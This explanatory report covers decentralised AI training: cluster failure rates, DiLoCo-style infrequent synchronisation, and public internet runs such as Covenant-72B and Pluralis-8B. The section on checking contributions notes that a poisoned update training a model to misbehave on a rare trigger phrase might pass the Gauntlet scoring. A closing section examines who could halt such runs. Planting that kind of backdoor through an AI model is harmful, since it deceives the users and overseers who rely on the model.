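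*Power Lines* also found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size. Zhang and colleagues had found nearly the same growth rate with a different set-up, which makes the result more credible. The newer evidence therefore favours the higher estimate of 3e30 FLOP over the original 2e28. There is still a limit, however, because with 100 times as many training tokens, a developer can use batches only 10 times as large, and so about 10 times as many machines, and the run needs 10 times as many steps.

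Extrapolating this far is risky. Epoch AI used the square-root rule to derive a batch of 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. *Power Lines* trained a model of 3.3 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens, 20,000 times fewer.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size rises during a run, so a network could start with few machines and make use of more as the model improves. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) agrees with Bergsma and colleagues that the number of steps needed at a given batch size depends mostly on the amount of training text and hardly at all on the size of the model. In practice, very small batches do worse, contrary to the 2018 formula, which implies that a batch of one example always makes the best use of the data. The 2026 paper fits a different formula that allows for this.

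### Failures

In a synchronous run, every machine waits for all the others, so one broken chip can stop the whole cluster. The more chips there are, the sooner one of them breaks:

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip / number of chips

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, assumes that each chip fails once a year. At that rate, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every 3.5 minutes, and one of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. In the team's simulation, a cluster of 1.2 million chips that stops completely at each failure spends 27% of its time on useful training steps, a share engineers call goodput. Goodput is this low even though the simulated cluster needs only tens of seconds to reorganise after a failure.

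The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, but real chips have failed less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's log for its Llama 3 model, which recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. That is one interruption every three hours, or one per GPU in almost six years if all the GPUs ran throughout. At that rate, 150,000 chips would have a failure about every 20 minutes, and 1.2 million would have one about every two and a half minutes. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), but automated recovery kept useful training time above 90%.

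Meta has since described much larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes, or one per GPU every 3.4 years. Recovery takes up to 10 minutes because the whole job has to restart from its last saved state. A 10-minute recovery leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. At the same failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 180,000 GPUs would fail every 10 minutes, so if recovery still took 10 minutes, the cluster would make no progress.

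Recovery also gets slower as clusters grow. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. Meta's engineers had already worked hard on restart times and doubted they could keep them stable at larger sizes, so they turned to a method that restarts only the faulty part of the cluster.

The failure formula assumes that the rate per chip stays constant, which is only roughly true. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that rate implies a failure every 50 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, not every 18 minutes. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 older GPUs in which the failure rate varied sevenfold over time. The formula is better for estimating whether a cluster will run for minutes or days between failures than for predicting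 the exact interval.

Some faults slow the cluster down without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. In synchronous training, all the machines wait for the slowest one, so one bad connection can slow thousands of steps.

A chip that calculates wrongly without reporting an error is harder to deal with. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to numerical faults in seven machines, and finding the causes took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Synchronisation makes such faults more dangerous because it passes a corrupted gradient to every copy of the model. A network that trained itself every night would need to catch these errors before they spread, and at Meta doing so still often required people.

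### Consistency

Even a network with fast links and reliable chips would need a rule for what to do when a connection breaks. Database engineers know this problem from the CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer put forward in 2000. Suppose a bank keeps copies of its accounts in two cities and the line between them fails. The bank must either keep serving customers in both cities and risk the copies disagreeing, or refuse transactions until the line is back.

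*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* carries the three properties in the theorem's name over to training:

- Consistency: every chip works from the same synchronised weights.
- Availability: training continues when hardware fails.
- Partition tolerance: training continues when links break or messages arrive late.

Ordinary synchronous training puts consistency first and gives up the other two. The taxi example shows why a network cannot have all three. Suppose machines A and B lose their connection to C and D before the first exchange. A and B average their gradients to get 1.5 and move their copy of the weight from 2.0 to 2.6. C and D get an average of −1 and move their copy from 2.0 to 1.6. The network now contains two different models. Preventing this would have required at least one pair to wait.

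The Google team presents this as an analogy and does not prove a theorem about training. The analogy is also weaker than it looks, because disagreement does less harm to a model than to a bank. A bank cannot settle two conflicting balances by averaging them, whereas averaging two copies' weights of 2.6 and 1.6 recovers the synchronised weight of 2.1. However, the copies drift further apart the longer they train separately, and only experiments can show how much drift is harmful.

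The shared-learning test also allows the copies' weights to differ for a time. A network could let them diverge for an hour, then merge them, and still pass if the merged model kept what each copy had learned.

### Which limits are physical

The speed of light is the clearest physical limit, but it would add little to training time. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a trip round the Earth takes about 0.2 seconds. If each of DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 updates required one such trip, the trips would take 13 hours in total. Almost all of the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example therefore comes from the low-bandwidth home connection and from sending every number after every step.

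Distance matters much more if a single copy of the model is spread across the planet. In the 120-layer example, tensor parallelism needs about 480 exchanges per step. If each takes 0.2 seconds, one step would take more than a minute and a half.

The latency wall is partly physical and partly a result of how people train models today. The 9 microseconds in the formula reflect current chips, networks and software. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought engineers might not be able to reduce this more than tenfold without a fundamentally different technology. The training algorithm requires a long sequence of steps because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. The critical batch size also depends on the algorithm. Methods that also use information about how the gradient changes might make much larger batches worthwhile, though it is unclear whether they will ever be practical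 for the largest models.

Some of the limits that failures impose likewise apply to every training method, while others come from the synchronous method. In a cluster with a million parts, something will nearly always be broken, whatever the method. But the synchronous method makes all the other chips stop until someone replaces the broken one, and Meta's figure of 44% is also specific to that method. The choice in the CAP analogy applies to every method, because two groups of machines that cannot communicate cannot learn from each other. Designers can, however, let the copies differ for a while instead of halting the run.

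If batches could grow much faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought likely, their latency limit would rise to 3e36 FLOP. A training run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

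## Experiments with training that synchronises less often

Researchers have tested how much drift between copies a model can tolerate mainly through experiments with DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication") and its successors. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo in 2023 as a way to train one model at several sites connected by slow links.

### How DiLoCo combines separate training

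1. All the groups start with the same weights.
2. Each group takes a fixed number of ordinary training steps, which researchers call H, on its own share of the data. The machines inside a group still synchronise at every step.
3. Each group works out how much its weights have changed over those H steps.
4. The groups average their changes.
5. An optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into new weights, treats the average as a gradient and applies it to the weights from step 1. This is the outer step.
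6. Every group receives the result, and the cycle starts again.

In the taxi example, suppose machines A and B form one group, C and D form another, and both groups start an outer step with a weight of 2.0. As in the example of the broken connection, the first group moves to 2.6 and the second to 1.6. Further steps don't change these weights, because each is the best fit for its group's own trips. The average of the two changes, +0.6 and −0.4, is +0.1, and adding it to 2.0 gives 2.1, the best weight for all four trips. The groups communicate only once per outer step, whether H is 1 or 500.

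Adding the whole average change is the same as averaging the groups' weights. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by giving the outer optimiser momentum, which adds a share of earlier updates to each new one. With typical settings (a learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9), the first update in the taxi example is 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.133, and the weight becomes 2.133. Averaging alone reaches the best weight, 2.1, in one round because the problem is so simple, so momentum overshoots it, though later rounds would bring the weight back. A real model is still far from its best weights after H steps, so letting updates in the same direction build up helps.

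Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, ran DiLoCo with a single group, which leaves nothing to combine and saves no communication. The error was still 0.1% to 0.4% lower than in ordinary data-parallel training at every model size they tuned. Some of DiLoCo's good results therefore come from the momentum in its outer optimiser, so they do not show that separate training is harmless.

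### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H, but each exchange covers all the weights at once, and the groups wait until it is over. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, splits the weights into fragments and synchronises them in turn. With 24 fragments and an H of 24, the groups exchange one fragment at every step, so they synchronise each fragment once every 24 steps. They keep training while a fragment is in transit and insert the merged version a few steps later. Epoch AI estimates that if the groups also round the numbers they send to 4 bits, they need about 100 times less bandwidth than with ordinary data parallelism.

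This rounding has a limit. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compared levels of precision in a model with 2 billion weights. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the error by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps the groups in step, so a broken chip in one group can hold up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, lets each group train at its own speed without waiting for the rest. A central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, holds the shared copy of the weights. It collects each fragment from the groups in turn, merges the versions and sends back the result.

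The synchroniser waits until a minimum number of groups, called the quorum, has reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one. If there is time to spare, the synchroniser then waits for other groups during a grace window, which lasts up to about the length of one training step.

The Google team tested both rules on a 2-billion-weight model, with eight groups running on two generations of chips. The slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added random variation in speed. Waiting for all eight groups gave a goodput of 84% and average scores of 54.4 on text benchmarks and 37.6 on vision benchmarks. A quorum of one raised goodput to 100%, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7 because the synchroniser was usually merging one group at a time. The grace window raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 and kept goodput at 100%.

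Groups that run at different speeds should not all count equally. The synchroniser gives each group an influence equal to:

tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

The table applies this formula to three made-up groups. Group B has lost half its chips, and group C is slow.

| Group | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens | Share of merged update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 24 | 1 million | 24 million | 57% |
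| B | 24 | 0.5 million | 12 million | 14% |
| C | 12 | 1 million | 12 million | 29% |

B and C have processed the same number of tokens, but B counts half as much because it used smaller batches, which give noisier gradients.

### Training through simulated failures

In its main experiment, the Google team trained a model with 5 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of text and images. The team compared eight decoupled groups with elastic data-parallel training, which drops the part of the cluster that contains a broken chip and continues with the rest. Elastic training loses less time than halting the whole run, but every machine still has to pause while the cluster reorganises. The team used its simulator to generate failures, again at a rate of one per chip per year.

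| | Simulated chips | Goodput | Text average | Vision average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elastic data-parallel | No failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Elastic data-parallel | 1.2 million | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups | No failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups | 1.2 million | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

At 1.2 million chips, the decoupled system did about one and a half times as much useful work in the same time, and the models scored almost the same. Goodput was higher because most failures interrupt only one of the eight groups, each of which has 150,000 chips. Elastic training on a single cluster of 150,000 chips also reached 88% goodput. With 16 groups, the simulated goodput rose to 93%.

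The 1.2 million chips were simulated, and the real hardware was on the order of a thousand chips. Whenever the simulation produced a failure, the team removed the corresponding share of the real batch. The experiment therefore tested how well a model trains despite lost data and out-of-date weights, but not whether the software would work on a million chips.

The team also says it chose the number of chips arbitrarily, and the simulated failure rate is higher than real clusters have recorded. At the failure rate of Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 350,000 do in the simulation. In the nearest simulated case, with 300,000 chips, goodput was 80% with elastic training and 96% with eight groups. The advantage of using eight groups would therefore be about half as large, though still worth having.

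One test did use real distance, training a model with 12 billion weights in eight groups spread over four regions of the United States. Each step took about as long as it would have with all eight groups in one data centre, whereas data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team had not reserved extra bandwidth, which a company planning a large project would do. It reported the speed of this run but not the quality of the model.

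### Averaging in pairs

Decoupled DiLoCo tolerates the loss of any group, but it depends on the synchroniser. Plain DiLoCo doesn't need a synchroniser if the groups compute the average among themselves, but then a single broken link can abort the whole exchange. Gossip methods avoid both problems by having machines average with one partner at a time.

Suppose the four taxi machines have drifted to weights of 2.4, 2.8, 2.0 and 1.2. If A pairs with B and C with D, the weights become 2.6, 2.6, 1.6 and 1.6. If A then pairs with C and B with D, all four have 2.1, the overall average. Random pairs rarely work out so neatly. On average, one round among *M* machines leaves this fraction of the squared disagreement:

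(*M* − 2) / (2 × (*M* − 1))

That is one-third for four machines and three-sevenths for eight. If an exchange fails, the only effect is that the machines' models differ a little more until the next round.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) splits each synchronisation into two exchanges. In the background exchange, machines keep training while they average their weights from the previous round. In the blocking exchange, they stop training to average their latest changes. Either exchange can take place among all the machines or in random pairs, and the blocking exchange is optional.

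The researchers, from the decentralised-training company Pluralis Research, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on eight machines, each with one GPU, that synchronised every 100 steps. The table gives perplexity after 30 billion tokens. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones, so lower is better. The last column comes from a simulation of home-style connections at 200 megabits a second.

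| Method | Perplexity | Time spent computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronising every step | 14.85 | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 53% |
| Pairs in both exchanges | 15.83 | 66% |
| All machines in the background, pairs in the blocking exchange | 15.60 | 66% |
| All machines in the background, no blocking exchange | 15.91 | 100% |

The machines never had to stop and wait for an exchange. The researchers estimated that training on a trillion tokens would take 16 weeks this way, compared with 29 weeks for DiLoCo, but with somewhat lower quality. Only the version that used pairs in both exchanges avoids averaging over all the machines, and it did worst when the network grew. Going from 8 machines to 16 raised its perplexity after 10 billion tokens from 19.4 to 22.2. DiLoCo's rose from 18.7 to 20.0, while training that synchronised at every step improved slightly.

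### The cost of adding groups

It is unclear how much quality a network loses as it divides into more groups. Charles and colleagues provide the most systematic data. They trained models of seven sizes with one, two, four and eight groups and tuned the settings for each combination. The groups synchronised every 30 steps, and each model trained on roughly 20 tokens per weight. They then trained two larger models with up to four groups, using settings predicted from the smaller models. The table shows the error relative to data-parallel training.

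| Model size | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 million weights | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

These small percentages matter because error falls slowly as computing increases, so reducing it by even 1% takes a lot more computing. Epoch AI interprets the results to mean that splitting a run into eight groups is as harmful as cutting its computing by a factor of 1.5. It then extrapolates "naively" to 10,000 groups and gets a factor of six. This figure follows if the factor is multiplied by another 1.5 each time the number of groups increases eightfold.

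A single figure of 1.5 leaves out the effect of model size. Charles and colleagues measured how fast error falls as models grow. At that rate, the gap in error between eight groups and data-parallel training is equivalent to about a 2.2-fold difference in computing at 35 million weights, but only about 1.25-fold at 2.4 billion. On the curves they fitted for each number of groups, four groups would overtake data-parallel training at about 4 billion weights and eight groups at about 10 billion. But four groups were still slightly behind at 10 billion, so the gap may close more slowly than that.

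*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports no such cost at eight groups, but the experiments differed in several ways:

- Charles and colleagues measured error on held-out text, while the Google team mainly compared benchmark scores, which are noisier. After identical further training, its data-parallel model scored 21.4 on a test of knowledge and 23.8 on mathematics, while the model from the run with simulated failures scored 18.3 and 28.7. A 1% difference in error would be hard to see among swings of that size.
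- The main Decoupled run used 200 tokens per weight, ten times as many as Charles and colleagues.
- The Google team synchronised fragments in turn and merged them in a different way. The groups' changes are nearly at right angles to one another, so the plain average of eight is only about a third as long as each one. The team averaged lengths and directions separately to avoid this shrinkage. With 16 groups, the new method raised the text average from 52.7 to 54.5, but with eight groups it gained only 0.3 points. Charles and colleagues used plain averages but tuned the outer learning rate for each number of groups, which makes up for some of the shrinkage.

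The amount of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. When the Google team trained a 2-billion-weight model on only 26 billion tokens, Decoupled DiLoCo trailed data-parallel training by 0.7 points on text and 0.6 on vision. With 1.3 trillion tokens, it led by 0.4 and 1.5 points. Runs with 5 and 9 billion weights used about 14 to 16 tokens per weight, closer to the conditions in Charles and colleagues' experiments. In these, Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly ahead on text but behind on vision, by 2.1 and 0.9 points. The evidence for parity is therefore strongest for long runs.

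Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis tested DiLoCo outside Google. When their results are converted from perplexity to error, DiLoCo with eight machines had 2.2% higher error than ordinary training after 10 billion tokens and 1.6% higher after 30 billion, close to the 1.3% that Charles and colleagues found for a model of similar size. With 16 machines, the gap after 10 billion tokens was 5.2%, a much steeper rise than Epoch AI assumed in its extrapolation. However, the Pluralis researchers used the same outer learning rate for 16 machines as for eight, although Charles and colleagues found that more groups need a higher one.

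A sixfold penalty at 10,000 groups is little more than a guess, since none of these experiments used more than 16 groups. A company may never need that many, because it can put 10,000 machines into eight large groups with fast links inside each, as Google's simulation did with 1.2 million chips. Volunteers with one machine each can't do this, so the uncertainty matters most for them.

### Results on the four tests

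DiLoCo and its successors still pass the shared-learning test, but each group's progress reaches the others after a delay. In Google's experiments, each fragment of the model waited 24 steps to be sent and took two more to arrive. At one to five seconds a step, the delay would be about half a minute to two minutes.

The hypothetical network that trains every night would need much longer gaps. Eight hours of training at five seconds a step comes to 5,760 steps, and the longest gap in these experiments was 1,000. When Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues lengthened DiLoCo's gap from 100 steps to 500 and then 1,000, its perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.7 and then 28.2. However, the whole run had only about 19,000 steps, so a gap of 1,000 allowed just 19 outer steps. Charles and colleagues found that gaps of up to 300 steps did much less harm. Larger models coped better with long gaps in their experiments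 but worse in the Pluralis ones. Charles and colleagues retuned the outer learning rate for each gap, which may account for some of the difference.

The machines in the hypothetical network would also learn from different work, while the groups in most of these experiments draw on the same mixture of data. In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on five machines, each using a different language. The machines ran at very different speeds and the system merged each update as soon as it arrived, so the fastest machine supplied 58% of the updates and the two slowest supplied 12% between them. By the time the slowest machines' updates arrived, the shared model had already changed about 15 times. Correcting the parts of late updates that conflicted with the model's recent direction lowered the final error from 8.29 to 7.91. The imbalance in speed remains a problem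 for a network that learns from its own work, because the shared model may learn most from the fastest machines even if slower ones have more useful experience.

None of these systems passes the own-signal test, because people chose the text and images they train on. None passes the reflection test either. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a controller that decides when to synchronise from the model's recent progress and how busy the machines are. But people wrote the scoring rule and required a gap of 128 to 512 steps between synchronisations. When the researchers placed the same number of synchronisations at random, users of the same machines had to wait too long for answers about as often as with the controller. Only a version that forecast bursts of demand did better than random timing, cutting late answers from 6.5% to 5.1%.

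The methods save time, which a network could in principle use to improve itself. When the Google team simulated adding spare machines for part of a run, at times quadrupling the usual number of groups, training took 38% less time. But the methods fail the compounding test, because the time saved went to the people running the experiment, and the model they were training did not help design the next version of DiLoCo.

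## Training runs carried out over the public internet

The researchers in the previous section controlled the machines they trained on. Other groups have trained models on machines that belong to separate owners and communicate over ordinary internet connections. The owners can switch their machines off at any time, and some may send false results.

### INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1, a 2024 language model with 10 billion weights, was an early test of DiLoCo over the public internet. The company Prime Intellect organised the run, which covered 1 trillion tokens. Approved participants supplied up to 14 machines at once, each with eight H100s. Each machine trained alone for 100 steps, then rounded its changes to 8 bits and exchanged them with the others. According to Epoch AI, the machines trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7, so they lost about 16% of their time. *Covenant-72B*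 (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives 8.3 minutes for synchronising, which makes the loss 18%.

The model was weak. Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that used a similar amount of computing at around the same time. When Lidin and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, it got 32.7%. Meta's Llama-2-7B got 41.7%, though it had trained on twice as much text. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model that Nous Research trained with approved participants, got 24.2% after its first run. We can't tell from these scores how much of the weakness came from training over the internet, because the models also learned from different text.

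### Covenant-72B and compressed updates

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues reported training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, data-centre GPUs one generation newer than the H100. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and each round used updates from an average of 16.9 of them and at most 20. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds synchronising, about 5.5% of each round. The run needed about 5,500 rounds, which would take roughly 80 days at that pace without interruptions.

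DiLoCo reduces traffic by synchronising rarely. Covenant's version, SparseLoCo, also makes each exchange smaller. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 146 times as many bits.

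Each participant keeps the changes it did not send and adds them to its next set, because some weights might never move if it dropped the smaller changes. In the made-up example below, training raises weight A by 0.5 and weight B by 0.3 in every round, and the participant can send only one change per round.

| Round | A and B, with leftovers added | Sent | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.5 for A | 0.3 for B |
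| 2 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.6 for B | 0.5 for A |
| 3 | 1.0 and 0.3 | 1.0 for A | 0.3 for B |

Without the leftovers, the participant would send A's change every time and B would stay the same. Covenant also shrinks the leftovers by 5% each round, so old changes fade.

The reported link speeds are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At 14 bits for every 64 weights, one participant's update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of these at 500 megabits a second takes about ten minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs. With a single 500-megabit connection per participant, synchronising would have taken about a third of the run.

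The finished model did much better than INTELLECT-1. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.5% for K2, a 65-billion-weight model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in a conventional cluster, and 65.6% for Llama-2-70B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, Covenant scored 80.6%, below K2's 82.9% and Llama-2-70B's 84.3%. These results show that an open run can produce a model about as good as some centrally trained ones of its size. They don't measure how much training over the internet affected the model's quality, because nobody trained the same model on the same text in one place. Llama-2-70B also dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training text.

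Lidin and colleagues call their run the largest of its kind, but 0G Labs (2026) disputes this. The company says it trained a 107-billion-weight model over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. In March 2026 it announced that it was retraining the model in public and would release the weights and test results. The claim about the 2025 run rests on the company's own account.

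### Checking strangers' contributions

Covenant rewarded participants through Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). Rewards attract people with spare machines, but they also give people a reason to fake the work. A mechanism called Gauntlet therefore scored the updates:

1. It checks that each participant is online and is working from the current model.
2. It applies a participant's update to the model and measures the error on a small batch of text before and after. Gauntlet tests only some participants in each round, so it keeps a running ranking, much like the ratings of chess players.
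3. It gives each participant its own share of the text to train on. If an update helps more with other text than with the assigned share, the participant may have copied someone else's work, and its score is negative.
4. It rescales the chosen updates by their median size, so that no participant can dominate the average with an enormous change.

On average, 24.4 participants sent an update in each round and Gauntlet used 16.9, so about 30% of the updates were wasted. Some of this waste was deliberate, because the organisers wanted spare participants to replace any who dropped out. The 5.5% figure for lost time does not include this waste.

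Gauntlet is better suited to catching lazy participants than careful saboteurs. It rewards any update that lowers the error on a sample of text, so an update that did this while also training the model to misbehave when given a rare phrase might pass.

Pluralis Research has relied on checking participants' software instead of their results. In an earlier run called Node-0, more than 1,700 consumer GPUs trained a model with 7.5 billion weights. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the system checked whether each machine was running the proper code, which he calls a weak form of verification. He gives the example of a machine that sends random gradients because they take less computation to produce than real ones.

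### Pluralis-8B and splitting a model between participants

Every Covenant participant had to hold the whole model, which required a powerful server. Pluralis divides the model between participants through pipeline parallelism, so a machine with one consumer GPU can join. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its public run, which trained an 8.6-billion-weight model called Pluralis-8B. The model has seven stages, and several machines hold copies of each. Coordinating programs send each passage of text through one machine per stage and back, giving more work to faster machines and skipping any that have failed.

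The difficulty is the traffic between stages. Each token is represented by 5,120 numbers at every boundary, so a passage of 4,096 tokens comes to 671 megabits. A 200-megabit-per-second link takes more than three seconds to send this, while a middle stage typically computes for only 0.28 seconds. Pluralis therefore built the model so that the full 5,120 numbers can be reconstructed from about 51, which cuts the transfer to about 0.03 seconds. Kryś and colleagues had left open whether pipeline parallelism allowed savings like DiLoCo's, and this hundredfold reduction suggests that it does.

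Slow links are less of a problem for larger models. Doubling the number of values per token doubles the traffic but quadruples the computing, because the tables of weights grow in both height and width. The machines then do twice as much computing for every bit they send. Network delays also matter less when each calculation takes longer. Part of this advantage disappears if the larger model needs more stages, since each extra stage adds a round trip.

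The copies of a stage also have to stay similar, so every 20 steps they averaged 5% of their weights in the background, choosing a different 5% each time. Averaging every weight once therefore took 400 steps, or about five and a half hours. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo needed at most a couple of minutes for this, so Pluralis-8B passes the shared-learning test, but learning spreads between its copies much more slowly.

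The run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and covered 500 billion tokens. Contributors supplied 330 machines in total, with about 60 connected at once. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. A new machine's copy of its stage was usually out of date by the time it finished downloading, so the machine received the averages without contributing to them for its first 500 steps, about seven hours. The training error rose when many machines left together around step 40,000, but it recovered within a few thousand steps.

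Contributors needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits a second, and the median was 703. Speed above the minimum made no difference to how much work a machine did. Machines with the longest network delays did about 40% less work than those with the shortest, though the two groups also tended to have different GPUs.

For the same theoretical computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster of H100s training a similar model. GPUs in the middle stages were busy only 42% to 50% of the time, partly because communication was slow and partly because Pluralis had put more machines there than it needed so that the run would not be held up when some left.

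Pluralis trained the same design on a conventional cluster for 27,000 steps, less than half of the public run's 60,000, and the error was slightly lower. This is a better comparison than Covenant's because both runs used the same text. But the cluster run also used the same compression and averaging, so the comparison shows only that unreliable machines did little harm. In a separate test on a model with about 1 billion weights, the team made machines fail during averaging. Learning slowed noticeably while fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed each round, and recovered after the faulty machines were gone.

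### Learning from the network's own attempts

INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B learned from text that people had selected. INTELLECT-2, another Prime Intellect project, used reinforcement learning. It started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights, and more than 800 machines took part.

1. Contributors' machines download a recent version of the model.
2. They write several attempts at each problem.
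3. A program scores the attempts and compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. Other machines adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely.
5. The new weights go out to the contributors, who keep writing with the old ones until they arrive.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only one is right. The average score is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below. If all four are right, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. INTELLECT-2 discarded such groups, so it needed more attempts. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that trained the model.

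This division of labour suits slow connections. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up tens of kilobytes. The weights are much larger, and downloading 32 billion of them at 16 bits each takes about 43 minutes on a 200-megabit link. But contributors don't have to wait for the latest weights, because this kind of training tolerates attempts from a model that is a few steps out of date, often two to five.

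INTELLECT-2 comes closer than the other runs to passing the own-signal test, because the network produced the attempts it learned from. Like AlphaZero, it passes only in part, because people chose the problems and the scoring method. The network had no way to change what it practised or detect that its scores had stopped being useful. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting, so that project did not develop the decentralised method further.

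### How fast internet training is growing

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models, such as Grok 4. The computing used in such runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

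| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Total computing (FLOP) | 6e22 | About 5e23 | 3e22 |
| Machines at once | Up to 14, with eight GPUs each | Up to 20, usually with eight GPUs each | About 60 from contributors and 44 from Pluralis, with one GPU each |

The runs published in 2026 have not kept up with that trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, by the standard estimate of six FLOP per weight per token, which puts it within the range that Epoch AI had already counted in December. INTELLECT-1's report came out 15 months earlier, so the growth is about fivefold a year, the same rate as the frontier. Pluralis-8B used only half as much computing as INTELLECT-1. Two runs are too few to overturn a five-year trend, but they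 don't show the gap closing.

Epoch AI doubts that projects training over the internet will gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade, and sees the supply of chips, rather than bandwidth, as the main obstacle. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have carried out a run of about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, which could buy enough AI chips for a run of 3e27 FLOP. Based on these comparisons, internet training could keep growing rapidly for another three to six years. But the companies with the most chips can build more efficient data centres and have little reason to join.

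Pluralis-8B attracted more volunteers than it could take. During the run, requests to join came from 612 different internet addresses, and Pluralis admitted 208 of them. It turned away most requests because the run was full. Pluralis limits the number of machines partly because the copies of a stage are harder to keep similar when there are more of them. A much larger run of this kind would therefore need better ways to coordinate machines, as well as more machines.

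### Who could stop a run

Someone was in charge of each of these runs. Prime Intellect chose the participants in INTELLECT-1, so it could have ended the run by excluding them. In INTELLECT-2, the contributors' attempts had no effect until the training machines used them, so whoever controlled those machines could have stopped the learning.

Covenant's participants could join and leave freely, but Gauntlet selected which updates counted, and all updates passed through storage run by Cloudflare. The organisers also changed the training procedure during the run. They held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps when fewer participants joined than planned, and later reduced the size of the outer steps by about a third when progress stalled. The network fails the reflection test because people noticed the problems and chose the remedies.

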